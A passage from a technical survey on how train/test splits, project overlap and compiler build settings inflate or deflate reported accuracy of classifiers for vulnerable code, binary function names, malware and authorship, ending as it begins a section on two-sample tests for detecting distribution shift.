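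*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) starts from public records of 1,740 security flaws in Java software and the code changes that fixed them. Its dataset has 30,637 methods (the Java term for functions) from more than 700 projects. Of these, 5,281 are vulnerable and 4,964 are patched versions of vulnerable methods. The other 20,392 come from the same file as a vulnerable method, from the same project or from a random project. The task is to tell from a method's text whether it is vulnerable.

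They took four language models that had already learned from large amounts of code and trained them further on the labelled methods. Besides the random split and the split by project, they used a split by time, which trains on flaws published before 2023 and tests on those from July 2023 onwards, and one that holds out whole families of flaws. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Random | By project | By time | By family of flaw |
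|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0.345 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.159 |
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 | – |

When the data is split by project, UniXcoder loses 14.8 points and GraphCodeBERT loses 8.7. The other two models lose 42.2 and 27.9 points, but shared projects are probably not the only reason for their drops. Szolnoki and Antal conclude that Java reproduces the gap of 15 to 40 points that Chakraborty and colleagues found for C and C++, but UniXcoder's drop is slightly below that range and GraphCodeBERT's is well below it.

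CodeBERT's F1 score of zero on the new projects is partly due to the threshold. Each model gives every method a probability of being vulnerable, and the test program flags the method if this exceeds 0.5, a common choice in the field. CodeBERT flagged no methods, so its recall was zero, and therefore so was its F1 score. Yet it ranked vulnerable methods above others fairly well. The area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC, summarises precision over all thresholds. For a random ranking, it roughly equals the share of positive examples, which is 0.17 if the held-out projects have the same share of vulnerable methods as the full dataset. CodeBERT reached 0.347, level with UniXcoder's 0.346 and close to GraphCodeBERT's 0.366.

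A lower threshold, chosen on a separate set of validation projects, would therefore have given CodeBERT a score similar to the others'. Szolnoki and Antal attribute the zero to the held-out projects' programming interfaces, which were rare in CodeBERT's earlier training data. That rarity should have made its ranking worse too, but the ranking was no worse than UniXcoder's.

A trivial rule that flags every method has a recall of 100% and a precision of about 17%, which gives an F1 score of 0.29. UniXcoder beats this rule by 15 points on the random split but only matches it on new projects, where GraphCodeBERT scores below it. Both models still rank methods much better than chance on new projects, so F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is a poor measure of what they can still do.

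Szolnoki and Antal report PR-AUC only for the split by project, so their results don't show how much the rankings worsened. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) reports PR-AUC for both splits. A detector that uses only simple measurements of the code and counts of short token sequences had a PR-AUC of 0.642 on a random split and 0.436 on new projects. The choice of threshold can't explain that drop, though a change in the share of vulnerable functions could explain some of it.

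The same study also measures what share of the vulnerable functions appear in the top tenth of the ranking. A random ranking would put 10% of them there. A version of the detector that used only the measurements put 15.6% there on the random split and 10.5% on new projects, so its small advantage over a random ranking almost disappeared.

JavaVulBench has a fifth split, meant to show how much near-copies matter. It removes methods that overlap by 80% or more and splits the rest at random, but Szolnoki and Antal report that it is currently equivalent to the plain random split. The dataset may contain few near-copies, though one would expect the filter to find thousands, because each vulnerable method is paired with its patched version and a patch often changes only a line or two. If a split puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set, a model that memorised the training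 copy would get the test example wrong, because the two have opposite labels.

Szolnoki and Antal also tested eight larger language models from 2023 to 2025, four general-purpose and four specialised in code, without training them on the dataset. On 200 methods from the held-out projects, their F1 scores ranged from 0.146 to 0.419. These models had learned from public code before the test, so splitting the dataset can't keep its projects out of their training data. Szolnoki and Antal therefore also used the split by time to score each model only on flaws published after its training data ended. They report that the four strongest models did better on these flaws, but in their table DeepSeek-v3 falls from 0.302 to 0.286. With at most 200 methods per model, differences of this size could easily be chance.

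### Names of functions in binaries

An analyst who recovers even part of a function's name from a stripped binary learns a good deal about the code. *BLens* (Benoit, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a network that suggests a name as a sequence of words. The data come from 10,047 C binaries in more than 3,000 Debian packages, and the paper counts each package as a project. The F1 score compares the suggested words with the words in the real name.

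They used two ordinary splits. The first keeps all functions from one binary together but lets other binaries from the same project fall on the other side. The second keeps whole projects together. They then made a strict version of the second by removing code that different projects seem to share. Three earlier methods went through the same tests:

| Method | By binary | By project | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
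| BLens | 0.772 | 0.460 | 0.294 |
| SymLM | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.195 |
| XFL | 0.625 | 0.295 | 0.085 |
| AsmDepictor | 0.407 | 0.200 | 0.090 |

(SymLM and AsmDepictor could process only some of the functions. BLens also beat each of them in every setting when Benoit and colleagues retrained it on the same functions.)

BLens loses 31 points when projects are kept apart, even though the looser split already keeps functions from the same binary together. A fully random split would probably have given a higher score still. The model's confidence threshold doesn't explain the drop, because Benoit and colleagues chose it afresh on the validation set for each split, at 0.398 for the split by binary and 0.194 for the split by project. Precision still fell from 91.7% to 65.5% and recall from 66.6% to 35.4%.

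Some of the remaining 0.460 comes from overlap between projects, as the scores for individual words show. On the split by project, BLens predicts the word `ocaml` with an F1 score of 0.975, because about 80 of the projects are libraries for the OCaml language and many contain code from its standard library. It scores 0.998 on `soap`, which occurs in the test project gridsite-clients. The related project gridsite is in the training set, and the split treats the two as separate only because their names differ. General words did much worse. `get` fell from 0.797 on the random split to 0.365 on the split by project, and `string` fell from 0.836 to 0.498, though `free`, for functions that release memory, fell only from 0.876 to 0.750.

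The strict test removes 6,491 of 23,875 functions. Of these, 2,644 have standard names that simple analysis can recover, and the other two tests count them as correct for every method. Another 2,526 are exact duplicates by hash. For most methods, removing these two groups lowered the F1 score by about 0.06. The last 1,321 probably come from shared code, although their hashes differ. Benoit and colleagues also deleted 40 telltale words, such as `ocaml`, from the remaining names.

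This last step makes the strict score too low as an estimate for new code. Benoit and colleagues drew up the list of words from those that BLens predicted best. They removed a function only if its name occurred in the training set and contained a listed word, and the prediction was at least partly right. Functions with completely wrong predictions stayed in, so the rule would lower any model's score, even if the model had memorised nothing. The score for new code with no shared components is probably between 0.294 and about 0.40, the score before this step.

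Part of the drop between the first two columns may also come from how answers are scored. A model trained on part of a project can learn which words its developers prefer, but in a new project it may describe the code correctly in different words and score zero. Benoit and colleagues give the example of a text editor function whose real name, reduced to the words in their vocabulary, is `remove_from`. BLens predicted `text_delete`, which is arguably clearer, and got an F1 score of zero. They examined only six such cases, so we can't tell how common this is.

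### Library calls that the compiler has dissolved

In another task on binaries, keeping projects apart made almost no difference. When a compiler inlines a library function such as `strcpy`, which copies text, the call disappears, and a decompiler may show only a few assignments in its place. Ahmed, Devanbu and Sawant (2021), in *Learning to Find Usages of Library Functions in Optimized Binaries*, trained a network called FuncRe to find the calls that Ghidra misses. To get labels, they built C projects from GitHub after adding a marker to each library call. The markers survive optimisation and appear in the decompiled code. This gave them labelled files from 459 projects.

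FuncRe had an F1 score of 0.54 when files from one project could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.50 when they could not. However, the first figure covers five optimisation settings and the second only three, because the other two had too few projects to divide. The table below uses the three settings that both tests share, with totals calculated from the published counts of hits and errors. The Ghidra columns cover all library calls, not just the ones that Ghidra misses:

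| Setting | FuncRe, by file | FuncRe, by project | Ghidra, by file | Ghidra, by project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-O2` | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| `-O3` | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| `-Os` | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

(Ahmed and colleagues print 0.52 for FuncRe at `-Os` on the split by project, but their counts give 0.54.)

Ghidra is a useful control because it finds library functions with a database of known patterns and was not trained on these projects. A change in its score can therefore only come from the difficulty of the test files. At single settings its score moved by eight or nine points, in both directions, so file difficulty may partly explain FuncRe's drop of 13 points at `-O3` and its gain of seven at `-O2`. Over all three settings, Ghidra's score fell by 2.4 points and FuncRe's by 2.8. The two tools have different tasks, so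 the comparison is loose, but FuncRe may have gained almost nothing from seeing other files of the same project.

### Why the gaps differ

The most likely reason BLens lost 31 points and FuncRe three is that their labels depend on different things. Developers choose the names of their own functions, so other functions from the same project help a lot in guessing them. The code of `strcpy` comes from the C library, and compilers inline it in much the same way whichever project calls it. Both studies reduced the familiar share, *q*, in the formula for the optimism gap, *q*(*f* − *g*). But accuracy on familiar projects, *f*, was much higher than accuracy on new projects, *g*, for function names, while the two were nearly equal for library calls.

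Vulnerabilities seem to lie between the two. Some mistakes look alike in every project, but projects also have their own frameworks and habits, and some have many more recorded flaws than others. A model that recognises the project can therefore base its prediction on that record instead of on flaws in the code. JavaVulBench limits this by taking many of its harmless methods from the same files and projects as the vulnerable ones. This may be why two of its models lost less performance than the C and C++ results would suggest.

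FuncRe's small gap applies only to new projects. All its files came from GCC or Clang on three versions of Ubuntu Linux, so the training and test files share these toolchains even when split by project. FuncRe could still do badly on the output of another toolchain. It was also trained on 1.2 billion unlabelled tokens of decompiled code before it was trained on labelled examples. If these tokens included code from the test projects, that would have narrowed the gap too.

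### Code that real targets share

Some researchers deliberately leave some overlap between training and test data. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Inlining Binary Function Similarity Detection*, trained a detector to decide whether a compiler had inlined one function into another. They divided BinKit's 51 GNU packages into training, validation and test projects, but did not remove code shared by several packages. They argue that a real target always reuses some existing code, and cite a report that 96% of software contains open-source components.

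This is correct if the test set and the real targets contain the same proportion of familiar code. But 96% is the share of programs that contain any open-source code, not the share of their code that is open source or comes from these particular packages. GNU packages probably share much more code with one another than with a router's firmware, for example. Jia and colleagues report 81% precision and 97% recall but give no results for tests without the shared code, so readers can't adjust these figures for a less familiar target.

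Benoit and colleagues also consider shared code a normal part of real use and treat the split by project as the realistic test. They publish the strict score as well, which readers can use if they expect less familiar targets.

A split by project can also be too severe for the question at hand. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts which lines of a program developers will remove soonest. It reports concordance, the chance that the model puts two lines in the right order, for which random guessing would score 0.5. Concordance was 0.83 when the split was by file, about 0.75 by commit (a set of changes that a developer saves together), and 0.72 when the model had to predict forward in time. A single commit often adds lines to several files, and these lines tend to be kept or removed together, so a split by file puts closely related lines in both the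 training and test sets.

Splitting by project gave the lowest figures of all. But the model was meant to predict the future of projects whose earlier data it was trained on, so the forward test is the right one. The project split measures something different, which is how well the model works on projects absent from its training data.

### Tests for comparing methods

A test that can't predict how a classifier will perform on new data can still show which of two methods is better. Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *One Task to Rule Them All*, argue this about classifiers that identify the website or service behind encrypted network traffic. They distinguish a trained model from the method that produced it. A trained model faces a distribution shift on any new dataset. A method can be judged by using it to train a new model on each dataset and testing that model on held-out data from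 the same dataset, so the shift doesn't affect the comparison.

When the methods were tested on each other's datasets, each did best on its own. DFattack identified 98% of the traces in the dataset from its original publication, while its rival UWTransformer identified 81%. On UWTransformer's dataset, UWTransformer identified 86% and DFattack 71%. Same-dataset tests can therefore compare methods, but one dataset isn't enough, especially if the developers of one method chose it.

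Akbari and colleagues then trained seven models on traffic from one network and tested them on a second network in another country, with the same 25 services as labels. Accuracy was between 71% and 93% on the first network and between 15% and 30% on the second. The ranking of the models changed much less, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two networks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because five of the seven models are variants of one design. The model that came first on the first network, with 93%, came third on the second. Choosing it would have given about 23% accuracy there instead of 29%.

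Even if two models keep the same order, the gap between them may change. *Refnd* (2026) reports on two models that predict how strongly short proteins act against microbes. On a random split, a neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the measured values, and a linear model's had 0.599. Separating related proteins cut the network's lead from 0.065 to 0.022, and under the strictest separation both models reached only about 0.51. Most of the network's lead on the random split therefore came from better memorisation of the training data. BLens, by contrast, increased its lead over XFL from 0.147 to 0.165 when projects were kept apart.

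### The argument over maps

Ecologists have had the most thorough dispute about whether separating test data from training data overcorrects. They measure something, such as the mass of the trees, at a few hundred places, train a model to predict it from climate and satellite data, and use the model to fill in a whole map. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so many ecologists use spatial cross-validation, which keeps the test points some distance from the training points. In a 2020 study of forests in central Africa by Ploton and colleagues, a model explained between 14% and 53% of the variance, depending on the kind of test.

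Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that this separation leads to underestimates of a map's overall accuracy. Most places on a map may be close to a training point, but spatial cross-validation tests the model only at places far from the training points, where it does worst.

They tested the argument on an existing map of tree mass for a 928 by 1,642 km region of the Amazon basin. They treated the map as the truth, trained a random forest on 500 of its points and predicted the rest, so they knew the real error. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the points. When the points were spread over the region, at random or on a regular grid, ordinary cross-validation gave a nearly unbiased estimate of the error. When the points were clustered, it underestimated the error. Both kinds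 of spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in all three cases, and the kind that excluded every training point within 350 km of a test point overestimated it by a large margin.

Their own remedy is to collect a new random sample of places from the whole map, which gives an unbiased estimate however much neighbours resemble each other. This works because the sample represents the places where people will use the predictions. The equivalent for binaries would be a random sample of the files that users will submit, with correct labels, but developers usually lack such labels.

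Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, replied by repeating the simulation with two more sampling designs. In one, the training points missed parts of the region, and in the other they all came from outside it. Ordinary cross-validation was reliable only when the points were spread at random, and was too optimistic otherwise. Spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic in most designs, as Wadoux and colleagues had found, but not when the model had to predict for a new area.

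Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore reject both as a general rule and propose making the test resemble the model's intended use. They measure the distance from each place on the map to the nearest training point, then choose the folds so that the distances from held-out points to the nearest remaining training point have a similar distribution. The result is close to a random split if the training points cover the map evenly, but the folds are far apart if the points lie in a few clusters. The method gave good estimates in three of the four designs. Linnenbrink helped develop it, so an independent test would be welcome, but the reasoning doesn't depend on this particular algorithm.

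### Matching the split to the use

The same rule applies to binaries. A developer who can obtain a sample of the files that users will submit doesn't need to label them. The developer can measure how close each function in the sample is to its nearest relative in the training set, then choose a split that gives the test functions similar distances. This extends the familiar share by measuring how familiar each function is, instead of counting it as either familiar or not. The distance measure can mislead, because two functions with similar instructions can still differ in whatever the label depends on.

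Without such a sample, the developer has to choose the split based on the classifier's intended use. *Raise or Check?* trains on other projects and tests on a new one because its method is for projects that have no labelled history. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), which describes a vulnerability detector meant to work across projects, puts each of 275 repositories wholly in the training, validation or test set. It also keeps only one function from each commit that fixed a flaw, so that a single flaw doesn't count several times in the score. Splitting by repository already puts all the functions from a commit in the same set.

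If users will have different mixes of familiar and new projects, one score isn't enough. The developer can measure accuracy on familiar and new projects separately, and each user can then weight the two scores by the mix they expect.

Sometimes no split of the data can reproduce the conditions in which a model will be used. When Linnenbrink and colleagues made the model predict for an area with no training points, every form of cross-validation underestimated the error, including their own method, because the new area had conditions that occurred nowhere in the sample. They recommend limiting both the predictions and the claimed accuracy to places that resemble the training data. Similarly, if every binary in a collection was built with GCC or Clang, a developer who holds out any project, or either compiler, will learn little about how well the classifier works on programs built with a third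 compiler.

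## Experiments that change the build or plant the overlap

When a researcher holds out whole projects, the score changes partly because some programs are easier to classify than others. Compiled code allows a cleaner experiment, in which the researcher builds the same source files twice, changing only one build setting, and runs the classifier on both versions. The setting doesn't affect who wrote a program or whether it is malicious, so the correct answer stays the same. If the classifier's answer changes, the setting must have caused it.

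Each program is its own control, so the estimate is also more precise. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 functions right in one build and 800 of 1,000 in another. If the functions came from two separate collections, the standard error of this ten-point drop would be 1.6 points, even if the functions were independent. If both builds contain the same 1,000 functions, and 120 went from right to wrong while 20 went from wrong to right, the standard error is 1.1 points. The advantage is usually greater when the functions come from few projects, because a project that is equally hard in both builds adds nothing to the difference.

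The score may drop because the classifier relied on a mark that the new build lacks, or because the new build destroyed information that any classifier would need. Retraining on the new build helps to tell these causes apart, since the score can recover only if the information is still there. Changing the build also suits some tasks better than others. For example, inlining removes functions from a program, so it changes the correct answers for a detector of function starts.

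### Which settings change code most

Kim and colleagues compared the effects of build options using BinKit's 1,352 combinations of them. They described each function by 47 counts, such as its numbers of loops, calls and arithmetic instructions. The relative difference between two counts is their difference divided by the larger one, so 8 calls and 10 calls differ by 0.2.

For each function, they picked the same function from another build and an unrelated function from that build. They then subtracted the relative difference from the first from the relative difference from the second. A large gap means that the function still resembles itself after the change. These are the average gaps over all the counts:

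| What changes | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Compiler version (GCC 4 to 8, or Clang 4 to 7) | 0.52 |
| Processor, x86 to ARM | 0.46 |
| Compiler, GCC to Clang | 0.44 |
| Processor, ARM to MIPS | 0.43 |
| Processor, x86 to MIPS | 0.42 |
| Optimisation level, `-O0` to `-O3` | 0.41 |

Going from no optimisation to `-O3` therefore changed these counts more than changing the processor did. Neighbouring levels differ much less, and `-O1`, `-O2` and `-Os` all produce similar functions. Kim and colleagues suspect that their tools misread some MIPS code, so the MIPS figures may be too low.

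Changing several build settings at once lowers performance more than changing one. The AUC for telling a rebuilt function from an unrelated one was 0.96 when only the optimisation level varied, and 0.93 when one build used GCC 4 at `-O0` for 32-bit ARM and the other used Clang 7 at `-O3` for 64-bit MIPS.

The ranking might be very different for other features. A network that reads raw bytes and was trained only on x86 code would not work on ARM code, even if the counts were similar. Compiler version comes last in this ranking, but the simple classifier of Kim, Genkin and Leach could reliably tell GCC 6 from GCC 8. So a setting that changes code very little can still leave a mark that a classifier can use as a shortcut.

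The method also understates the effect of inlining, because it can only compare functions that exist in both builds. This excludes any function that the compiler inlined everywhere and then deleted. Among the functions it could compare, turning inlining off appeared to matter little, with an AUC of 0.967 even at `-O3`.

### Forcing the compiler to inline

Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications*, studied this setting alone, with 20 models on five tasks. For each call, Clang estimates the cost of copying the called function into the caller, and inlines the call if that cost is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 225 at `-O2`, 250 at `-O3` and 5 at `-Oz`, which aims for the smallest file. Various conditions then adjust the cost and the threshold. For example, the last remaining call to a function that is private to its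 source file starts with a cost of −15,000, so Clang nearly always inlines it.

At `-O1` to `-O3`, Clang inlined about 33% of the functions in an average binary. Abusabha and colleagues tried 12 compiler options and found that raising the inlining threshold and lowering Clang's penalty for each call mattered most. They also turned on link-time optimisation, which lets the compiler inline functions across source files. With this and a threshold of 200,000, Clang inlined 79.6% of the functions in coreutils. They call such builds "extreme inlining", although the settings varied, with some packages using a threshold of 2,225 at `-Oz` and others using link-time optimisation at `-O3`.

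| Task | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Matching functions across builds | 6 | F1 down 12.6% on average |
| Predicting function names | 2 | F1 down 24.0% and 75.7% |
| Detecting malware | 6 | Average F1 from 0.98 to 0.78 |
| Identifying the malware family | 6 | Average F1 from 0.87 to 0.41 |
| Finding known vulnerable functions | 4 | Ranking score down 69% on average |

(The last row compares builds with and without ordinary inlining. Its four models also took part in the first task.)

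In the matching task, ordinary inlining lowered F1 by only 3.6%. Inlining mainly reduced recall, which fell by 21.2% under extreme inlining, so the models' main error was missing functions that did match. One model, Asm2Vec, did worse on pairs without inlining than on pairs with it, which Abusabha and colleagues traced to the large number of pairs comparing `-O0` with `-Oz`. The groups of pairs therefore differ in more than inlining, so the average drops only roughly estimate its effect.

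No type of model was consistently resistant. A convolutional network lost the most in identifying malware families, falling from 0.81 to 0.25, but it lost less than a random forest in detecting malware. The naming model that generates names word by word lost 24.0%, while the one that chooses from a fixed list of words lost 75.7%. Part of the second model's loss may come from its being retrained on a smaller and less varied dataset than its developers used.

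The search for vulnerable functions comes closest to the ideal experiment. Abusabha and colleagues took 12 functions with known flaws from the software of two routers and looked for each in OpenSSL, which they had built with and without inlining. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right function, so it is 1 if every search puts that function first. One model's score fell from 0.321 to 0.004 on one router. Another's rose from 0.550 to 0.625 on the other router, but that test had only four functions, and a single function moving from second place to first would add 0.125. The 69% is an average of percentage changes, some from scores already close to zero. The mean score fell by about half, from 0.20 to 0.10.

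In the malware tasks, the source code varied. The classifiers were trained on files collected in the wild, but the altered test files were new builds from the leaked source code of Mirai and Gafgyt, two malware families that infect networked devices. The new builds probably differ from the wild files in compiler and libraries as well as inlining. Some used an inlining threshold of 225, the default at `-O2`. Scoring these separately would show how much of the drop comes from recompiling and how much from inlining.

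The malware detectors also seem to have relied on a mark left by the build process. The most influential feature was the number of instructions that the extraction tool could not categorise. One of these, `rep stosq`, was common in the malware samples. It fills a block of memory with a value, which harmless programs also do, and compilers differ in when they use it.

### Carrying an analysis from one build to another

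Changing the build does less harm to an analysis that relies on properties compilers preserve. In *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY*, Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues (2026) compiled several versions of 248 open-source projects, using GCC and Clang on Linux and Microsoft's compiler on Windows. They decompiled each build of functions affected by 100 known vulnerabilities and scored their similarity from 0 to 1 using CodeBLEU, which compares the wording, grammar and data flow of two pieces of code.

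| | Clang | GCC | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| GCC | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Microsoft | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Cells on the diagonal compare different builds from the same compiler. Two GCC builds (0.54) are only a little more alike than a GCC build and a Clang build (0.45), which fits BinKit's finding that the optimisation level matters at least as much as the choice between these compilers. Microsoft's builds may resemble one another more because they used only two sets of options. Their low similarity to the others could reflect the different compiler, the different operating system or both, and separating these effects would require programs built with Clang on Windows.

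Liu and colleagues then tested whether an analysis still works when the build changes. A language model received a description of a vulnerability, the patch that fixed it and the decompiled function, and wrote a strategy for finding that function. A second model, Qwen 3.6, used the strategy to search a binary without function names. On the original builds of 329 vulnerabilities, its first guess was right 3% of the time without a strategy and 83% of the time with one written by Claude Opus 4.7.

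On altered binaries, the success rate fell by 12 to 15 points for each of the four best strategy writers. Binaries from a different version of the program were the hardest, even though the code in those for the other operating system looked least like the original. The different-version binaries made up about half of the altered ones, and their source code had changed too, so a change of build alone would probably cause a smaller drop.

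This test is less demanding than it seems. Liu and colleagues describe each strategy as written for one reference build of a function, but they also include a second build in the prompt. They tell the model to rely on what the two builds have in common, and suggest the names of imported functions, text strings and the pattern of calls. A classifier trained on a single build gets no such hint about which features are stable.

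### Who wrote this program?

Sometimes a classifier is unaffected by a change of build because it isn't using the code at all. Caliskan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of 100 programmers wrote a binary, and reported 96% accuracy. Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this result in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*

The data come from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Each programmer solved the same nine tasks, so the classifier could not identify a programmer by the choice of task. It learned from eight of each programmer's solutions and had to attribute the ninth. Its features were patterns in the decompiled code and short sequences of instructions.

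Ali and colleagues obtained 63% accuracy with 100 programmers, where guessing would give 1%. With 20 programmers they obtained 82%, compared with 99% in the original study. They confirmed that binaries contain evidence of authorship, but much less than the original figures suggested. Accuracy also depended on which programmers were in the sample, ranging from 70% to 89% across five groups of 20.

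At first, optimisation seemed to make almost no difference. Ali and colleagues then found that one of the pipeline's two disassemblers, ndisasm, treats the whole file as code, including headers, text and the table of symbols. They limited it to the section that contains code and trained the classifier again. These are the accuracies for 20 programmers:

| Optimisation level | Whole file | Code section only |
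|---|---|---|
| `-O0` | 81.6% | 68.2% |
| `-O1` | 80.7% | 57.4% |
| `-O2` | 79.1% | 54.2% |
| `-O3` | 80.1% | 54.0% |
| `-Os` | 80.2% | 56.2% |

Going from `-O0` to `-O3` lowered the score by 1.4 points when the classifier used the whole file and by 14 points when it used only the code. The classifier had seemed robust because many of its features came from parts of the file that optimisation leaves largely alone. Of the 33 most important features from ndisasm, 29 were not really instructions. Six came from source file names that the compiler had stored in the binary. Those names included the programmer's username, so the classifier could partly read the label directly from the file.

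The code-only figures may still be too high as a measure of style, because Ali and colleagues did not change the other disassembler, which annotates instructions with the names of the functions they call. When they instead stripped the symbols from unoptimised binaries, accuracy fell to 57.7%, below the 68.2% from the code-only test. They trained and tested at the same optimisation level in every case, so the figures measure how much evidence of authorship survives optimisation, not how well a classifier trained at one level works at another.

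Both studies used the same disassembler, so its mistake doesn't explain why the replication scored lower than the original. Ali and colleagues did not have the original dataset, so the programmers and tasks may have differed. They also used only one of the original study's two feature-selection methods and kept 200 features instead of 53. Any of these differences could have contributed, and the experiments don't show which did.

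### Letting a model see the test data

A researcher can also start from a clean split, add some overlap and measure how much the score rises. Rosenblatt and colleagues, and Roth, did this with labelled copies, which sometimes raised the score a great deal. In *Impact of Data Snooping on Deep Learning Models for Locating Vulnerabilities in Lifted Code*, McCully, Hastings and Xu (2024) planted a subtler overlap.

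Their detectors work in two stages. After machine code has been translated into a compiler's intermediate language, an embedding model turns it into lists of numbers. A neural network then uses these numbers to decide whether the code is vulnerable. An embedding model learns which pieces of code tend to occur together and needs no labels, so researchers may want to train it on every available file. McCully and colleagues deliberately trained theirs on data that included the samples used to train and validate the second-stage network.

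The overlap did not significantly change the detectors' performance, most likely because the embedding model had seen the code but not the labels. In the formula for the optimism gap, *q*(*f* − *g*), this kind of overlap makes examples familiar without making the classifier much more accurate on them. McCully and colleagues also mention that samples they dropped at random may have contained features the detectors needed, which could have hidden a benefit from the overlap.

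This is one null result on one task, and a larger embedding model could memorise more. But it makes the earlier concern about FuncRe's unlabelled training code less pressing, because such exposure needn't raise the score much. The usernames in the authorship study are a far more serious leak because they contain the label.

### Training on many builds

One remedy for a classifier's reliance on a single build is to train it on many. This works or fails depending on whether the classifier is later used on programs built with the same settings or new ones.

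Kim and colleagues tested their method on a new program built with familiar settings. They used BinKit's 51 packages to choose the features that best matched functions across builds. They then searched OpenSSL, which is not among the 51, for the function containing the Heartbleed security flaw. They compared 24 builds with one another, covering three processors, four compiler versions and two optimisation levels. The right function ranked first in 89% of the 552 comparisons. That is a good result for a simple method, but every comparison concerns the same function, and all the processors, compiler versions and optimisation levels were also in the training data.

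Abusabha and colleagues tried somewhat less familiar builds. They added files with more inlining to the training set of their malware detectors, both harmless programs and malware, and used different thresholds from those in the test files. The scores below are for the test files with extreme inlining:

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
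| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Plain neural network | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Abusabha and colleagues conclude that the extra training helps neural networks and does little for other models. But the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a file by the training files most similar to it, gained more than either network. All six models found less of the malware after the extra training. F1 still rose for three of them because their precision rose to about 0.99. These three had apparently learned the useful lesson that heavy inlining doesn't make a harmless program malicious.

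The test was also easier than a test on new malware would be. The added malware and the test malware were both compiled from the leaked source code of Mirai and Gafgyt, so only the settings were new. Recall still fell, which is rather discouraging.

Obfuscation is a more drastic change, in which a tool rewrites a program to make it hard to understand. In *On the Learnability, Robustness, and Adaptability of Deep Learning Models*, Uhm, Kwon and Koo (2025) trained one version of BinShot, a function-matching network, on code obfuscated by O-LLVM and another on code obfuscated by Tigress. They report that training on obfuscated code gave better results on such code than training on a much larger amount of ordinary code. However, it was hard to get one model to do well on both tools' output. Success on transformations absent from the training data depended on how complex they were and how the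 tool implemented them.

The way the two tools disguise addition illustrates the last finding. O-LLVM tends to insert random constants, so it might replace *x* + *y* with *x* + 7 + *y* − 7. Tigress more often uses logical operations, and might produce (*x* XOR *y*) + 2(*x* AND *y*). Both expressions give the same sum, but a network that has learned to recognise addition in the first form has learned little about the second.

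Some of the comparisons change several things at once. The new versions of BinShot also had a different encoder and could read inputs twice as long, so the training data may not be the only reason they beat the original. Uhm and colleagues compiled the O-LLVM programs with Clang and the Tigress programs with GCC, and the Tigress programs all came from coreutils. Training a model on one tool's output and testing it on the other's therefore changes the compiler and the mix of software as well as the obfuscator. Building the same coreutils programs with Clang and GCC without obfuscation, and measuring how well each model transfers between the two builds, would help separate these effects.

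Training on more builds should help most when the new build lies between those in the training data. A detector trained at `-O1` and `-O3` would probably cope with `-O2`, since neighbouring levels produce similar code. A new compiler or obfuscator can produce code unlike any in the training builds, and adding more optimisation levels from the old compilers doesn't prepare a classifier for that. Similarly, the function-start network still did poorly on Clang's output after it was retrained with random padding.

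To measure robustness to new builds, a developer has to hold out a whole setting, such as one compiler, just as a grouped split holds out a whole project. Holding out both a project and a compiler gives four scores, one for each combination of familiar or new programs and familiar or new builds. If the same test programs are used in both kinds of build, the difference between their scores measures the drop in performance caused by the new compiler rather than by harder programs. The three compilers in the dataset of Liu and colleagues would allow three such tests, although holding out Microsoft's would also change the operating system.

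## Detecting the shift, with detectors of malicious prompts as the example

A developer can test how well a classifier works on a new compiler's output by holding that output out of the training data, but only if the dataset already includes it. More often the new files come from users without labels, so the developer can't measure accuracy on them but can still check whether they resemble the training data. Statisticians call such checks two-sample tests, because they test whether two samples could have come from the same distribution.

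### Training a classifier to tell two datasets apart

A *source classifier* predicts which of two datasets an example came from. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to use one to test whether datasets A and B have the same distribution. The method takes equal numbers of examples from A and B, labels each with its dataset, then shuffles them and splits them into a training set and a test set. A classifier trained on the first set predicts the dataset of each example in the second, and its accuracy is compared with that of guessing. If A and B have the same distribution, no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on average, so a much higher accuracy is evidence of a shift.

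The error of the source classifier also gives a distance between the datasets. Suppose it assigns a share *s* of A's examples and a share *t* of B's examples to B. It is then wrong about *s* of A and 1 − *t* of B, so its error is ε = (*s* + 1 − *t*)/2, and the difference between the two shares is

*t* − *s* = 1 − 2ε

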